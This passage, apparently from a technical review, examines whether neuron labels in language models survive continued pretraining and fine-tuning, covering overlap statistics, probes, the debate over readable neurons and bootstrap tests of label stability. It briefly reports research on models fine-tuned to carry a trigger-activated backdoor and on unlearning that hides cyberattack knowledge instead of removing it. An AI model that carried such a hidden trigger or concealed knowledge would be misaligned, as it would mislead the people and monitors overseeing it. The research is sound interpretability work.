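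How stable the group looks also depends on which step the comparison starts from. Nearly every neuron in the final group was already in it at step 50,000. But of the 555 neurons in the group at step 2,000, at most 31 (6 percent) were also in the final group. The model was already good at choosing the correct verb at step 2,000, so a researcher who labelled an "agreement neuron" then would most likely have picked one that later left the group.

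Two of the ten smaller models behaved differently, and both had loss spikes (sudden rises in the training loss). In one, none of the 12 neurons in the group at step 50,000 was among the 30 at the end, although the model's agreement performance had not dropped. In the other, 1 of the 35 neurons in the group at step 50,000 remained. Whether neurons stay stable may thus depend on training going smoothly.

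Even neurons that stayed aligned could start to work differently. In Pythia-1B, an attention head in layer 15 at first carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A head in layer 13 later took over most of this role, and many of the agreement neurons came to act through it. The main head for this role also changed in six of the ten smaller models. None of the three alignment scores would detect this kind of change, or a change in outgoing weights.

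### Neurons for facts and neurons shared between models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, studied OLMo-7B, a language model without mixture-of-experts layers, and got results closer to Wilam's. They tested 906 simple facts and associations, such as the capital of a country. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output raised the log-probability of the right answer, then compared the top 1 percent of neurons at neighbouring checkpoints. The Jaccard index peaked at 10.2 percent after about 70,000 steps and fell to 4.9 percent by step 600,000. This means that neighbouring checkpoints shared on average about 19 percent of their top neurons at the peak and 9 percent by step 600,000, while random sets would share 1 percent.

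The fall may be partly an artefact, because the checkpoints seem to be further apart after step 70,000, and Wilam's false settling dates showed that the distance between checkpoints strongly affects overlap. Wang and colleagues also don't report a noise ceiling, so part of the apparent turnover could come from small differences between neurons near the cut-off. Still, the selected neurons clearly mattered, since removing them cut the model's accuracy on the facts by 96 percent on average.

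In OLMoE, the Jaccard index rose to 44.2 percent by the end of training, which corresponds to an average overlap of 61 percent. The router could account for part of this overlap. If it sent every prompt to the same 8 of 64 experts, only an eighth of the neurons would be active, and randomly chosen sets of them would overlap by 8 percent instead of 1, which is far too little to explain 61 percent. OLMo and OLMoE also differ in their training data and number of layers, so comparing them does not show that the experts made the neurons more stable.

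*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports the most stable neurons. It tracks neurons that have close counterparts in separately trained models. More than 80 percent of the neurons with a counterpart at 100,000 steps still had one at later checkpoints, and in the last two layers the figure was consistently above 90 percent. Only about 6 percent of all neurons have counterparts at the later checkpoints, so chance can't explain this overlap.

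However, a neuron can remain universal even if its feature changes. If it switched from responding to dogs to responding to cats, it would still count as universal as long as another model had a similar cat neuron. To check for this, one could correlate each neuron's activations at 100,000 steps with its own activations at 300,000 steps on the same text.

### What counts as the same neurons

The studies disagree less than their main results suggest, because they track different groups of neurons. The table shows the share of neurons in each earlier group that were still in the later group.

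| Study | Neurons followed | Interval | Share remaining | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Representational drift in a code model* | The 5 percent that respond most to a Python construct | 84 billion to 2 trillion tokens | 14 percent | 5 percent |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMo | The 1 percent that matter most for a set of facts | Neighbouring late checkpoints | 9 percent | 1 percent |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMoE | The same | Neighbouring late checkpoints | 61 percent | 1 percent |
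| Yao and colleagues, Pythia-1B | The smallest group responsible for half of agreement | Steps 50,000 to 143,000 | 71 percent | 0.02 percent |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | Neurons with counterparts in other models | Steps 100,000 to 300,000 | Over 80 percent | About 6 percent |

The size of the group is probably not the main reason for the difference, because Wilam found nearly the same turnover, relative to what was possible, with stricter and looser cutoffs that selected from 744 to 14,424 neurons on average. How far the neurons score above the cutoff may matter more. If a neuron needs a score of 1 to belong to a group and training typically changes scores by 0.5, a neuron with a score of 1.2 will often drop out, while one with a score of 10 almost never will. Yao and colleagues selected a few neurons that together had a large effect on one decision, so many of them may have been far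 above the cutoff. Most of Wilam's 7,373 carriers can't stand out that much from the rest.

A neuron like 1,442, which Davies picked from 458,752 for its strong match with one word, is probably more like the neurons in the small agreement circuit. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, so a dog neuron could well be universal. Its chance of surviving pretraining may then be higher than Wilam's 14 percent. But we can't estimate that chance from the more stable groups either, because none of these studies measured whether individual neurons kept their match with a feature.

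Layers and experts also tend to look more stable than single neurons. In OLMoE, the importance of whole layers hardly changed after the first 100,000 steps, but about 39 percent of the top neurons still changed between the last checkpoints that Wang and colleagues compared. Zhou and colleagues found many intervals in their mixture-of-experts models in which the router sent tokens to almost the same experts while the ranking of the neurons changed considerably. Tracking only layers or experts would have missed most of this change.

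Using both methods on the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of neurons. Pythia would be a good candidate because its agreement circuit has already been mapped, and 166 of Wilam's 188 original constructs passed the initial check on Pythia-1.4B. If the large sets of carriers kept changing in Pythia while the small agreement circuit stayed the same, the disagreement would come from the choice of neurons rather than from differences between the models.

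## What can be said of a single neuron after retraining

Suppose a researcher finds that neuron 1,442 has the same alignment with the dog direction before and after fine-tuning. These observations are not enough to conclude that the neuron represents dogs. A neuron can match a feature by accident and keep that match through fine-tuning, or it can match the feature reliably while the network uses its output for something else.

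The first observation supports a label only if the neuron's score is higher than the best score from an equally large search over random directions. Even then, "pets" or the token "dog" might fit the neuron better than the concept of dogs, so the researcher has to score those labels too.

The second observation adds less than one might expect. The fine-tuned network inherits its weights from the original, so measuring it again isn't an independent replication. What survival tells us depends on how likely an accidental match would be to survive:

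odds that the match is real, after = odds before × P(survives | real match) / P(survives | accidental match)

The best match among 14,336 random neurons has a cosine of about 0.064 with the dog direction. If that neuron turns by 2.6 degrees, the average estimated above for Llama 3.1 8B, its cosine is still 0.064, give or take 0.0007. An accidental match would therefore survive almost as surely as a real one, so the ratio is close to 1 and survival barely changes the odds that the match is real. If the neuron turns by 45 degrees instead, the cosine of an accidental match would fall to about 0.045 on average. Survival is therefore better evidence of a real match after heavy retraining than after light chat training.

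### Four outcomes

In the table, "above the baseline" means the neuron's score in the original network is higher than that of the best random match. "Stable" means the score changes no more than it would between two measurements of the unchanged network.

| | Stable after fine-tuning | Changed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the baseline** | The neuron matches the feature in both networks, on the kind of text tested | If the score falls to the baseline, the label is true of the original network only |
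| **At the baseline** | The score is a stable arbitrary projection and supports no label | The score supports no label, unless it rises above the baseline, which makes the label true of the fine-tuned network only |

A near-perfect correlation between neurons' cosines with a feature direction before and after fine-tuning is evidence of a stable feature only if random directions give a clearly lower correlation. Every neuron has some cosine with every direction, including meaningless ones. Suppose a researcher draws one random direction and computes its cosine with all 14,336 neurons in a layer, before and after fine-tuning. If every neuron turns by the same angle, the correlation between the two lists is roughly the cosine of that angle, which is 0.999 for 2.6 degrees and still 0.71 for 45 degrees.

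When a score starts above the baseline and then falls to it, the original label was correct for the original checkpoint and should specify that checkpoint. Many scores will fall but stay above the baseline, and whether the label is still useful then depends on the purpose. If a neuron's correlation with "dog" drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the label accounts for 16 percent of the variance in the neuron's activity instead of 64 percent. That may be far above chance but too low for a monitor to rely on.

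A score at the baseline gives no support for the label. The neuron may still be related to the feature, since a different score may show a match, as with neuron B in the toy network.

### Readable features on changing neurons

A linear probe can keep reading a feature while the neurons that carry it change, because it adds up weak evidence from many neurons. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons carry "dog". Each one's activation averages 0.5 higher in dog texts, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One of these neurons alone can classify only 60 percent of texts correctly. Summing all 100 raises the difference to 50 but the noise's standard deviation to only 10, so accuracy rises to 99.4 percent.

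Now suppose further training replaces 86 of the 100 carriers with other neurons, leaving 14 percent of the original set, roughly the share that remained in OpenCoder. A new probe fitted to the current carriers again reaches 99.4 percent accuracy. The old probe still adds up the original 100 neurons, of which only 14 carry the feature. The difference shrinks to 7 while the noise stays at 10, so the old probe's accuracy falls to 64 percent, even with a new threshold. A study that fits a new probe at each checkpoint therefore shows that the network still has the information, but not that a particular neuron still carries it.

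A neuron's label can also stop fitting even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular to each other without lying along the neuron axes. For example, two neurons might carry two features, with "dog" on the first and "question" on the second. If training rotates both features by 45 degrees, each neuron responds equally strongly to both. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but a newly fitted probe can still separate the features perfectly.

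### What the neuron does with the feature

The alignment scores describe what makes a neuron active, which can be quite different from what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which neuron 2,760 of layer 28 adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". The neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture from its inputs alone, but its output has a clear common element.

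One can test whether the dog neuron still has the same effect after fine-tuning by replacing its activation with its average value in both the original and fine-tuned models, then measuring how much worse each model predicts words about dogs. Repeating this with matched neurons gives a baseline for the damage, and measuring predictions on unrelated text shows whether the damage is specific to dogs.

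Arora and colleagues traced whole circuits using neurons, so one could also trace a circuit in the model before and after fine-tuning and check whether the neuron has the same place in it. Holding a neuron at an extreme value, as Davies did with the dog neuron, is a weaker test because it shows only what the neuron can make the model output. Replacing the neuron's value with its average shows how much the model relies on it in ordinary text.

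If removing the neuron has no effect, other neurons may serve the same function. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A small effect in both models is therefore hard to interpret, and researchers may need to remove a group of neurons with similar labels.

The most direct comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a base model with its counterpart in a fine-tuned model that had been deliberately trained to have a quirk, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. In one case study, they conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This is encouraging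 for anyone who wants to reuse the base model's neuron labels, though such narrow training may not be a good guide to ordinary chat training.

They also studied "unlearning", which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore stop giving certain answers while keeping much of what those answers depend on. In such a model, a neuron's label might be as accurate as before but a poor guide to what the model will say.

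### The dispute over readable neurons

All of this assumes that neurons have describable meanings. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, argues that most do. The essay labels a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each sign a "pole". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

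Cammarata helped establish the view that networks pack unrelated things into single neurons. He and other researchers cited a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to detect further features related to those it already detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

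The 90 percent figure depends heavily on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing, as Cammarata warns in a note. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He asks readers to treat the number as a rough indication.

As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, it also can't be compared directly with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, but the tools changed between the two studies, and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable may have changed too.

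Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that one may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when some other neuron is also active. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is more hopeful, but it also accepts that Cammarata could be right about the neurons and wrong about what they imply.

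Loose definitions are a serious worry because a person who looks for a common theme can often find one. Szegedy and colleagues found visible themes even in the images that scored highest along random directions. Some of Cammarata's explanations pass a harder test. thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that responded to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". That check could easily have failed, so it is much better evidence than a theme proposed after seeing the examples.

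A random-direction control would address the worry more generally, by applying the same tools to random mixtures of neurons and counting how many seem to have one main function. If 85 percent did, an estimate of 90 percent for real neurons would mean little, but if 10 percent did, the estimate would be impressive. Cammarata gives no such figure with his estimate.

The technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, does include random-direction baselines. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced what activates each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and what later parts of the network do with its output. They then grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Their claim is more cautious than the essay's title, since they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and argue that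 a short description covers a neuron's important activations.

Using their descriptions, a language model could also tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is useful, but a label that is too broad can pass it easily, because "pets" would separate dog texts from random texts about as well as "dog" would. High accuracy can also mislead when the neuron fires rarely. If 1 in 100 passages strongly activates the neuron, and the language model misjudges 5 percent of those passages and 5 percent of the rest, only about 16 percent of the passages it flags will strongly activate the neuron.

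In a stricter test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The test covers the neuron's effect on the model as well as its inputs, so it comes closer to showing what the neuron does.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model needs few neurons at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the selected experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. A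 larger model's neurons may therefore be easier to interpret individually, even though there are far more of them to interpret.

The larger shares in Gemma are a reason for caution about neuron labels. Researchers usually derive a label from a neuron's strongest activations. If a model also depends on weaker ones, the label describes only part of what the neuron does, and fine-tuning could change the rest without affecting the label.

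None of these results shows that a neuron keeps its meaning when training continues. Cammarata's "iy" neuron was readable at each stage, but its label still had to change. Suppose 1 percent of texts contain "iy" and the neuron at first fires on exactly those. If it later also fires on another 1 percent, such as texts with "do it yourself", its correlation with the label "iy" falls from 1 to 0.70. An alignment score would fall too, although the neuron has only become more general. A neuron can also be stable without being readable, since one that responds to an unreadable mixture could respond to the same mixture after further training.

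Cammarata reports that neurons spread into neighbouring subjects during training from scratch in every case he has examined. If fine-tuning has the same effect, old labels would more often become too narrow than completely wrong, which would make them easier to reuse. The essay's examples do not test whether fine-tuning has this effect.

### Labels that depend on the dataset

A neuron's label depends on the probing dataset, the images or texts researchers choose for finding it, so the label can change even when the network does not. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this instability in image classifiers using the statistical bootstrap.

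They draw n images at random, with replacement, from a probing dataset of n images and find the neuron's best label on this new dataset. They repeat this 100 times, then build a set of plausible labels, starting with the most frequent and adding the next most frequent until the set includes the best label from at least 95 of the runs. Because the network processes the images only once, 100 runs took only about 30 percent longer than one in their timing test.

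They applied the bootstrap to two labelling methods, Network Dissection (NetDissect), described earlier, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to score how well each candidate word fits. The table gives averages over neurons.

| Network | Method | Frequency of the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90 percent of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9 percent | 3.1 |
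| ResNet-50 | NetDissect | 79.2 percent | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2 percent | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | NetDissect | 91.3 percent | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7 percent | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | NetDissect | 27.8 percent | 7.0 |

These frequencies limit how often two runs can give a neuron the same label. If the most common label has an average frequency of f, two runs on the same neuron agree with an average probability between f² and f. That is between 45 and 67 percent for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, and between 8 and 28 percent for NetDissect on ConvNeXt-Base. If a study used NetDissect to label ConvNeXt-Base before and after fine-tuning, with a new sample of images each time, most labels could change even if the neurons stayed the same.

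The AlexNet study used the same images both times, which removes this sampling noise but not the problem of near ties between labels. It would therefore help to know how many of the units that changed label already had an unstable label before retraining.

Yan and colleagues also derive how much data a reliable label requires. When the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, their bound on the probability p that one run picks the wrong label becomes

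p ≤ 2C e^(−nΔ²/2),

where C is the number of candidate labels and Δ is the lead of the best label over the next. With 10,000 images, 1,198 candidates and a lead of 0.05, p is at most 0.9 percent. With a lead of 0.04, the bound rises to 80 percent and guarantees almost nothing.

The bound depends on how far the best label's score is ahead of the runner-up's, not on how high it is. With enough images, even a random direction gets the same best label every time, however poorly the label fits. A label that is stable across bootstrap runs therefore has the same weakness as a stable alignment score and needs the same control, a comparison with random directions. The method can be run on these because it works for any direction in activation space.

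The guarantee for the set of plausible labels depends on two assumptions. The first is that the right label is among the candidates, which is false if the neuron detects V shapes and the list contains only cats and cars. The second is that the 100 runs are independent samples, but they all draw on one dataset. If every dog in that dataset stands on grass, all 100 runs may confuse dogs with grass. Only a different dataset can reveal this kind of error, and for a chat model it should include conversations as well as web text.

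### Deciding whether to reuse labels

A developer who has labelled a base model's neurons and wants to reuse the labels on a fine-tuned version doesn't have to explain why a neuron still matches its feature, so control directions with the same starting angle are optional. The following procedure combines the tests that matter for reuse.

1. Decide what the labels are for. A description or monitor depends on what activates the neuron, while steering depends on what its output does. A monitor also needs its old threshold to work.
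2. Test the labels on the base model with texts that played no part in choosing them. Drop labels that do not beat the best match from an equally large search among random directions. Where bootstrap runs disagree, keep the set of plausible labels instead of one.
3. Run the same texts through the fine-tuned model, along with texts typical of its new use. Compute the scores and the random baseline again, and treat a change as real only if it exceeds the difference between two sets of similar texts in the base model.
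4. Keep a label if it still beats the baseline and fits better than its rivals, such as "pets" for "dog". If a rival now fits better, change the label. If nothing beats the baseline, leave the neuron unlabelled.
5. Before using a label to explain or control behaviour, intervene on the neuron in the fine-tuned model and compare the effect with that of matched neurons.
6. If there are too many labels to check, test a random sample. If all of 300 sampled labels hold, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the whole collection fail. This says little about any particular neuron, so test each neuron that a safety monitor relies on individually.
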